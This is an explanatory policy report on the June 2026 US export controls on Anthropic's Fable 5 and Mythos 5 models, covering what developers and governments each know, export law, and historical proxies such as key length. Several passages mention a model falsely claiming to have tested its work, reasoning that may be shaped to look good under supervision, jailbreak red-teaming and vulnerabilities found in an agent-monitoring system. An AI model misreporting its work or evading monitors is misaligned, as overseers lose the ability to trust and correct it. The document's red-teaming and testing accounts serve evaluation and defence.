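# What governments and AI developers know about frontier models, and how it shapes export controls

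## What do developers know that governments do not, and what do governments know that developers do not?

Export controls let a government forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a licence. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce applied them to two artificial intelligence models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic, and lifted them 18 days later. To decide such a case well, officials need to know what a model can do, who could use it to do harm, and how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. The company has much of that knowledge, and intelligence agencies have some of the rest, which the company cannot get. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side has relevant facts that the other lacks, and with frontier AI both developers and governments have such facts.

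### Models, exports and the agencies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step during training until the model produces useful text or code. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers who want to keep control therefore leave the weights on servers and sell API access, which lets customers send requests and get answers over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run them, and nobody can recall the copies.

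A hosted model usually comes with safeguards such as training to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. A jailbreak is a way to make the model do what the safeguards are meant to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours.

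The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them and grants licences for exports that would otherwise break them. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. So an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported it to China. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Many items covered by the EAR need no licence, because one is required only when a further provision says so. Most published software falls outside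 the EAR.

Hosted models fit this scheme badly. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights never leave American territory and only access to a capability crosses the border. Whether access alone can be an export is still disputed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact with the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, now helps decide which AI models count as dangerous in cyberspace. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models for the British government.

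### One model, from training to release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products with the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them on 9 June, describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners.

During training, the developer knows how much computing power, what data and which methods it is using, and almost nobody else does. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, and Anthropic's own account of the training process gives no figure for computing. The developer also saves and tests snapshots of the unfinished model, so it can see a dangerous ability develop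 before there is a product for a regulator to examine. At this stage, a government learns of the ability only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

Outsiders probably see least of a model when only the developer's staff are using it. A public product leaves evidence such as user complaints, press coverage and independent research. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that a model used only internally leaves none of this, so regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. The internal version may also be more dangerous, because companies often keep "helpful-only" variants for research, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal models with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial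 protocols before and during testing.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, narrows the gap a little by requiring developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state doesn't receive the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking the summaries independently. To fill the gap, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to disclose what share of their computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and where internal models outperform public ones. The paper acknowledges that developers have reasons to withhold these figures, which could alert a competitor to a new training run or expose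 a trade secret.

For Mythos 5, the internal stage supplied the main evidence for one of Anthropic's central risk judgements, that the model cannot yet automate AI research. Anthropic gave the most weight to the finding that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company published examples of failures, including a case where the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end but had not. Officials can read these examples, but they cannot easily repeat the staff's experience of working with the model.

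A government can see the most of a model during testing before release, if the developer agrees. The important thing to see is the model's raw capability, with its safeguards off. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks and awards up to 16 flags for progress, Anthropic reports an average of 10.75 flags for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for its earlier public model, Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the same tests with Fable 5's safeguards on, they triggered in 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, at which point a customer would ordinarily get Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but a customer testing it from outside learns about its safeguards and rather little about what the model can do without them.

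Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but gave outside testers different versions of the model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. According to Anthropic, as reported by Quartz (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of their safeguard classifiers, the small AI systems that screen requests and answers. The testers used them to find universal jailbreaks, which the companies then worked to fix.

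Even once a model is on sale, only its developer can see how people use it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that all traffic to the two models is subject to mandatory 30-day retention. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Eduard Kovacs reported Anthropic's reply in the trade publication SecurityWeek. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only public information, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no genuinely dangerous breach. That may well be right, but nobody without the logs could confirm it.

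Jailbreaks are the only item on the list that an outsider can know about before the developer does. Anthropic knows about the ones its own testers and bounty hunters report, but anyone else who finds one may keep it secret, sell it or take it to someone else. Researchers at Amazon found the technique behind the June 2026 order, which came after the government learned of their report.

### What governments hold

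A developer can see when an account is behaving suspiciously, and Anthropic has promised to share its threat reports with government partners before publishing them. But no company has an intelligence service, so developers are much less able to tell who is behind an account, what that person's employer wants, or whether a foreign service is planning to steal the weights. In the System Card, Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by theft, but says it does not currently believe such states are prioritising the attempt. The overall risk assessment depends heavily on this judgement about foreign governments' intentions, which intelligence agencies ought to know more about than an AI company. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a policy research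 centre at Georgetown University, argues that government intelligence would be useful to AI companies. It suggests building on existing channels for sharing cyber threats or setting up a dedicated centre for AI.

Governments also know the criteria they use to judge models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure these capabilities. The director of the NSA determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves open how much a company will learn about the threshold or how close its next model is to it. There is a sensible reason for the secrecy, since a detailed list of what the NSA finds alarming would be useful to an attacker. But it means a developer can know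 its model's score on every public benchmark without knowing whether the model is over the threshold.

Governments can also know more than a developer does about competing models. Anthropic took most of its comparison figures for other developers' models from their published results or from public leaderboards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST says that some were of unreleased state-of-the-art models. CAISI can therefore judge whether a worrying result is specific to one model or common across the market. This may be the most useful thing the government knows when making an export decision, because it bears on marginal uplift, which is what a model adds beyond the tools people already have.

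The government's knowledge is spread across agencies, however. The NSA has some of it and CAISI has some, but BIS, which administers export controls, may not have either agency's information at hand when it has to act quickly. NIST mentions a task force through which experts from different agencies share what they know about AI and national security.

### What neither side knows

Developers could not give governments a complete description of a model even if they wanted to, because they do not have one. Nobody programs abilities into a model one by one, so people have to find them by trying. Drawing out the most a model can do, called elicitation, has no clear end point. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic got more from it the more expertise they brought. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language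 models, and two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams is a small sample, but the result was the strongest sign in any single test that the model might stand in for rare expertise, and Anthropic would not have got it by questioning the model alone.

Tests are sometimes too limited to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. To do so, it would need more hard tasks, more time and more information from the developer. The developer could disclose the information, but the extra tasks and time would require money and effort whoever does the testing. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep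 up* (2026), that a properly difficult cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Developers get surprised too. When Anthropic released the successor model Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic had not yet reached the higher estimate in June, so it was not hiding it then.

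### Hidden facts, hidden actions and two kinds of error

Information asymmetries come in two forms that call for different remedies. A hidden fact is something true of the model, such as its score on ExploitBench with the safeguards off. A hidden action is something the developer did or failed to do, such as how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, how well it guards the weights, or whether it cut corners before a launch. A government can learn a hidden fact by borrowing the model and testing it, within the limits of the tests, but this helps much less with a hidden action.

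Anthropic has made two statements that an official with full access to the finished model could probably not confirm. It says that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It also disclosed that technical errors during training had accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to supervision in a small fraction of cases, which is a concern because a model might learn from that supervision to write reasoning that looks good. Checking such statements requires examining the company's practices, and this kind of examination can uncover problems. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

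Governments also act in ways that developers cannot observe. A developer that hands over an unreleased model cannot check how carefully officials store it or who else sees the results. This is presumably why the executive order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections around such access.

Without the missing knowledge, an official may control a product that is harmless or adds little risk, or may leave a dangerous one uncontrolled. Both mistakes are possible with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official who has seen only the scores from tests with safeguards off may conclude that Fable 5 is a weapon on general sale, even though an older model would handle most of its customers' cyber requests. One who has seen only Fable 5's refusals may see no cause for concern and overlook the capabilities a thief would gain by copying the weights.

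A needless control is easier to notice than a missed danger. Customers complain within hours, and the company has a strong incentive to prove the government wrong using evidence that only it holds. A missed danger shows no sign until somebody exploits it, and if the model's weights are public by then, no later order can retrieve them.

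## What must officials establish before they control a model?

How much officials have to prove depends on which legal power they use. Before they can add a new technology to the control list under the procedure Congress set in 2018, several departments must consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would work, and the public must have a chance to comment. To stop one company from exporting one product, the Commerce Department can send the company a letter that gives no reasons. The department controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter.

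### Exporters classify their own products

Most exports leave the United States without any official examining them. The exporter checks its product against the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists controlled items by technical description. If the product matches an entry, the exporter assigns it that entry's code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An entry for a machine tool, for example, sets a level of precision, which the maker can compare with its own measurements. If a product falls under the EAR but matches no specific entry, the exporter can usually sell it abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries, to certain barred buyers or for certain barred uses.

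An exporter that is unsure how its product is classified can ask BIS for a ruling by submitting the product's specifications, usually with a suggested classification. The exporter can also ask for an advisory opinion on how the rules apply to a planned transaction. BIS bases both answers on what the exporter submits, so an error or omission in the request carries over into the answer.

This procedure suits a frontier model badly, because even its developer cannot describe it fully, and in June 2026 the control list had no working entry that told developers what to measure. (An entry for model weights existed on paper, but Commerce was not enforcing it.)

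When an export needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and states what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. Executive Order 12981 lets the Departments of Defense, State and Energy review applications and gives them 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and, if necessary, to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the Defense Department's role in this process as key. Reviewers can add what they know about the buyer, and US officials sometimes visit a buyer's premises to check what happened to the goods. However, reviewers depend largely on the application for information about the product itself. A false statement is an offence, but an honest exporter can still leave out a capability it has not discovered.

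### Emerging technologies under section 4817

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the EAR. One of its provisions, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, deals with technologies too new to be on the list. It requires the president to run a regular process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies only if it is essential to US national security and falls outside five classes of critical technology that other provisions already cover, such as weapons and nuclear equipment. Congress did not define "emerging", "foundational" or "essential".

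BIS began in November 2018 by asking for public comment on 14 fields, including artificial intelligence. A congressional commission on China later criticised Commerce for failing to produce the lists the Act called for, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS has since controlled individual technologies under the section, and in 2022 it stopped trying to label each one as emerging or foundational.

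Officials have to take three factors into account when they identify a technology, and each would need its own evidence if the technology were a frontier model:

- **Development abroad.** Officials need to know how good the best foreign models are, and how soon others will match the American one.
- **The effect on development in the United States.** A control may cost a company the revenue that pays for its next model, or cut its foreign engineers off from their own work. Most of the figures are in the company's books.
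- **How well the control would limit proliferation.** This depends on whether foreigners could get the same ability from an open-weight model, a stolen copy or another American company.

Testing a model's capabilities gives officials very little of the information they need, because most of the factors they must establish concern the world outside the model.

Officials must consider the listed factors, but the section does not require them to reach any particular finding. It sets no minimum level of danger and no standard of proof. The president could identify a technology as essential even after concluding that China already had something similar, as long as officials had considered that.

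The section sets stricter requirements for where officials get their information. They must draw on public sources, classified information (including anything relevant from the Director of National Intelligence), reviews of foreign investments, and Commerce's advisory committees. ECRA's statement of policy adds that the work should use the expertise of industry and academia. At least half the members of one committee, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, are supposed to have security clearances so that officials can share classified material with them. Congress thus foresaw that outside experts and intelligence agencies would each have some of the relevant information, and it provided a committee where they could share it. Whether anyone used that committee for Fable 5 is not public.

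Officials must also hold a notice-and-comment period, in which they describe what they intend to control and anyone may reply. For a frontier model, this would probably be the best check on the evidence about marginal uplift. A rival developer could point out that its own model does the same thing, and a security researcher could say that the worrying behaviour is routine defensive work. But the process would take months, and it could draw attention to the weakness that worried officials.

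Once a technology is on the list, Commerce decides how strictly to control it. It must consider the countries that US restrictions already cover and the likely users and uses, and it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The section does not oblige Commerce to require a licence for the sale of a finished item that a company generally makes available to its customers. A model on public sale arguably fits that description, but Commerce could still require a licence for it.

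Commerce may act through "interim controls", and the section gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, relied on this power in June. But the section allows controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the process with the three factors and the comment period. Read literally, this means officials must finish identifying the technology before they send a letter about it. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for that process to end, because they are meant to apply in the meantime. That argument is reasonable given the power's purpose, but it fits the wording less well.

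Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). It asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it. The letter cited the wrong paragraph for this requirement, but the requirement exists. It also asked which tests Commerce had relied on, who had run them, whether other models on sale had the same capability, and whether Commerce had measured all of them against one standard. These questions set out what a careful decision would need better than anything in the regulations does.

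The members' question about other models concerns a disagreement over the purpose of a control. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials control a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough by itself. The first requires up-to-date knowledge of models worldwide, which agencies may lack. The second is much easier to administer but could reach nearly every frontier model. Hoefer also presents the case for the capability-based approach, which is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of novelty may act too late. Section 4817 is closer to the incremental-risk approach because it requires officials to consider foreign development and the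 likely effect of a control. The regulation that Lutnick cited alongside it contains neither factor.

### A letter to one company

That regulation is section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Under paragraph (a), an exporter needs a licence to supply any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Even if the exporter does not know this, BIS may inform it under paragraph (b) that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to such a user.

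The regulation does not define the phrase further. It gives no probability, measure of harm or type of evidence that would make a risk unacceptable, so BIS must judge. The risk must involve a military-intelligence user, which is roughly an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces, or a military-intelligence use, which is roughly work on military items that supports such a user. A criminal gang that used a jailbroken model to break into hospital computers would fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. A test showing that a model can write attacks would therefore not be enough to meet the standard in good faith. Officials would also need some reason to think that a listed country's military intelligence service could get hold of the model and would use it.

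The notice, known as an is-informed letter, can be very short. BIS must tell the company which exports now need a licence, since otherwise the company couldn't comply. BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. It need not set out its evidence, compare the product with others, give an end date or say what would persuade it to withdraw the requirement.

Lutnick used this freedom fully in his letter of 12 June. He demanded a licence application before any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic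 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic said at the time it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Two weeks later, a second letter relaxed the requirement in a similar style. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to adjust the requirement if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A developer could learn from the two letters that its safeguards had gone from inadequate to adequate, but not what standard Commerce had applied.

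In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Brian Egan writes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a broader public rule. In August 2022, for instance, BIS told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell two of its most powerful chips to China, and a general rule followed in October. A letter works tolerably well in a case like that because the company knows exactly how fast its chips are and can guess the threshold for control. Leaving out the reasons also protects intelligence sources and avoids publicising a working jailbreak.

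Egan finds the breadth of the order on Anthropic unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some basis in the public record. But it sees no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Commerce could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because diversion usually runs through third countries and nationality is easy to fake online. That may be true, but Commerce has published no evidence that people misuse accounts in these ways.

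### Temporary listing under 0Y521

The EAR also provide an option between a private letter and a full listing. Commerce can put an unlisted item in a temporary category, 0Y521, if it decides, with the agreement of Defense and State, that the item would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrants control for foreign policy reasons. The "Y" stands for a letter that shows the kind of item, such as D for software or E for technology. The listing expires after a year unless Commerce extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry, and the government is meant to use that time to seek agreement from other countries.

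BIS has used the category for AI before. In January 2020 it listed software that trains a neural network to pick out objects in satellite images, and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The entry described the software's functions in enough detail for companies to check whether their products were covered. Officials imposed the control quickly and asked for comments afterwards.

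Mayer Brown suggests on Mondaq that BIS could likewise set a published threshold for frontier models, once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. All developers could then measure their models against it. Officials would have to write a description that covered Mythos 5 but not ordinary coding assistants, which is harder than naming two products in a letter. They would also have to defend that description when a competitor's model met it. This would improve the quality of evidence, because a published test applies to everyone and a bad one is easy to spot. But a threshold based on classified capabilities might be impossible to publish in useful detail.

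### What a court can examine

In most areas of federal regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a company challenge an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must then produce the record it had when it decided, and a judge checks whether it considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation. Agencies therefore have an incentive to build the record before they decide.

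ECRA removes most of that incentive. Its section 4821 exempts functions under the Act from the APA's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. The comment period in section 4817 is a separate requirement that Congress wrote into ECRA. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the exemption against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had placed on a list of restricted buyers over alleged forced labour. The company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but such a claim succeeds only if the violation of the statute is clear and serious. The court refused to suspend the listing.

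A judge can decide a claim of that kind without seeing a red-team report, because the question is whether Commerce had the power to act, not whether it was right about the model. Courts can also hear constitutional claims, such as a claim that an order violates freedom of speech. A judge may consider some facts in those cases, but a developer has no general right to have a judge weigh the evidence of danger. Congress limited judicial review because export decisions often rest on secret intelligence and diplomacy, which judges are poorly placed to second-guess.

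A reviewable record can help a company challenge a government decision. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a district court examined the record behind the company's designation as a supply-chain risk and found the decision arbitrary and capricious. But review doesn't guarantee that a company wins. In related litigation, a split panel of the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. In an export case, the company might never get to argue over the record.

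So the law lowers the amount of evidence that officials must show, and readers cannot tell from the letter how much Commerce had. Officials may have had a detailed classified assessment of Fable 5 or one worrying report from another company.

### Is access an export?

All of these powers require an export, and it is doubtful that there is one when the weights stay on American servers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce took two new steps in the June letter: it treated an AI model as an item under the EAR, and it treated access to the model as an export.

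BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud services for years. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it published advisory opinions on customers who rent computing power or use software over the internet. These opinions have led the industry to rely on the rule that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule on deemed exports, which says that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it does not necessarily release its technology. Fable 5 customers see the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

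Defenders of the order reply that an advisory opinion is guidance on one set of facts, and that an agency can change its position. They add that the opinions date from a time when cloud customers mostly supplied their own data and expertise, whereas customers of a frontier model pay to use the model's. They also argue that if the fear is that a foreign intelligence service will use Mythos 5 to find software flaws, the harm to victims is about the same whether the service has a copy of the model or only an account. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

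Two theories would connect access to the existing rules. The first relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough of the original's ability is transferred, the argument goes, giving access amounts to releasing the technology. Anthropic's complaints about distillation by Chinese companies help Commerce make this argument. In response, Harvard Law Review compares access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good one for foreign users in the United States. It is less decisive for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export of software, although Anthropic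 doesn't send those users a program.

As an alternative, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item, so a model's instructions to a user abroad for making a controlled weapon component could be an export. Because the text crosses the border, this theory avoids the argument about release. But the June letter didn't mention individual answers or name any controlled item that they would help someone make.

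What officials must establish depends on their theory of what counts as an export. A theory based on distillation requires an estimate of how much ability a given volume of answers can transfer. If officials argue that the answers themselves are controlled, they need examples of the model's output and a controlled item that it matches. The letter treated access alone as an export, which requires neither kind of evidence. Commerce's position on Anthropic's foreign employees was stronger, because staff who handle the weights directly receive the technology on almost anyone's reading.

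The legal categories are hard to apply. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been exempt from the EAR altogether under an exemption for published software, because its software was already widely disseminated. But the company's best argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it difficult to say that Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

### The Legion suit and the Remote Access Security Act

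A customer took the question to court on 23 June 2026, when Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the order cut them off at once. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

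Legion claimed that the order exceeded what ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions, allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court for a preliminary injunction and to set the order aside. The APA claim would have had to overcome the exemption that defeated Changji Esquel in the same circuit. The claim that the government lacked the power to issue the order was more promising, because it had never been clear that access to a model counted as an export.

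Legion also argued that the models and their outputs were "informational materials", a category that the sanctions statute protects from control so that books, films and the like can cross borders. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. But section 4817 bars Commerce from using its powers over emerging technology to control anything "described in section 1702(b)", which contains the protection. Since Lutnick relied partly on section 4817, Legion had some basis for its argument, if a court were willing to treat a language model as something like a book.

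No court ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days. A short order is hard to challenge because the customer has what it wanted before the government has to file its defence, and the evidence stays private.

Congress could settle the point about access by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Supporters mostly have chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)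 says the bill would stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to access advanced AI chips that they are not allowed to buy. But the text covers any item under ECRA, and a model would qualify if courts agree that it is an item.

Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt. The bill would also do little to raise the standard of proof, because "could pose a serious risk" is about as open as "unacceptable risk". Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed, in secret if necessary, of the danger behind any planned regulation on remote access, how the regulation would reduce it, and the effect on the economy. This duty applies to regulations, so a letter to a single company might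 not trigger it.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still said that only the House had passed it. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* did not name this bill among them. BIS has meanwhile targeted remote computing through a November rule that requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres and for some uses of chips already there. Because the rule attaches the licence requirement to hardware, it avoids most of the argument over whether logging in remotely counts as an export.

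## Why have regulators used key length, computer speed and training compute as stand-ins for capability?

The November 2026 rule on data centres applies to chips. Officials can count those, but not what a customer will manage to do with them. Export regulators have faced this problem for decades. They worry about abilities that a product's data sheet doesn't list, such as hiding messages from American codebreakers or simulating a nuclear explosion. So they choose a proxy, a number on the data sheet that tends to rise with the ability, and set a threshold for it.

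A useful proxy is a quantity that the exporter knows before the sale and an outsider can check. It should also be hard to reduce without reducing the capability it stands for, since otherwise companies will redesign their products to fall below the threshold. Even a proxy that meets these criteria tends to become outdated as technology changes, and a regulator who cannot measure the capability directly may be slow to notice.

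### Key length

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but it quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Under this rule, exporters could read the key length off their own designs, and the NSA did not have to reveal which codes it could break.

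Key length is about as good as a proxy gets for an attacker who simply tries every key, because it determines exactly how many possible keys there are. But it doesn't account for other weaknesses, including predictable keys. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two graduate students at Berkeley, found that the Netscape web browser generated its keys from guessable information such as the time of day. This made even the 128-bit version, which was too strong for ordinary export, far easier to break than its key length implied.

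The limit also became outdated. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using computers at his institute. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The rule had kept foreign customers' messages weak enough for the NSA to break, and now a moderately funded criminal could break them too.

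Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, to study the whole policy. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. Most of the study committee's members had security clearances and received classified briefings. The committee concluded that the secret details mattered in particular operations but were not central to arguments about encryption policy, so people without access to them could usefully debate the policy in public.

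That conclusion applies only partly to frontier models. A public debate can settle whether the government should license AI models and on what general grounds. Deciding whether to allow the export of a particular model is closer to the operational matters for which the committee thought classified material was important. Outside cryptographers in 1996 could also work out the strength of a published cipher for themselves, an advantage that outside AI researchers lack.

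In January 2000 the US government dropped the ceiling on key length for most commercial exports. Exporters instead had to submit each product for a one-time technical review, describing its algorithms, key lengths and key handling, and for some products they had to report sales afterwards. Much of this system survives, although many ordinary products now need only the exporter's own classification. The government gave up a limit that foreign competitors were already undermining, and gained regular information about what American companies were selling.

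It was probably a good trade for the NSA. A similar one for frontier models would be harder to arrange because AI developers, unlike encryption companies, cannot write down exactly how their products work.

### Computer speed

Officials feared that foreign governments would use supercomputers to design weapons and break codes. As a proxy for these uses, they chose speed, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The manufacturer calculated this figure from the machine's specifications, so officials didn't have to know which calculations a Chinese weapons laboratory wanted to run.

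But ordinary computers kept getting faster, so regulators had to keep raising the threshold. From 1996, computers exported to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. By January 2001 the threshold was 85,000, and a year later President Bush announced an increase to 190,000, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

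Officials usually justified these increases by foreign availability, meaning that buyers could already get comparable machines elsewhere or would soon be able to. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly questioned the evidence for this. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), it examined the Stanford University study on which the 1996 thresholds largely rested. According to GAO, the study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that the export of such machines could no longer be controlled, and it did not assess how countries of concern would use them. GAO also studied the market itself and found that foreign subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales. Those subsidiaries had to obey US controls, so a computer on sale in another country was not necessarily available to a buyer the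 US government wanted to block.

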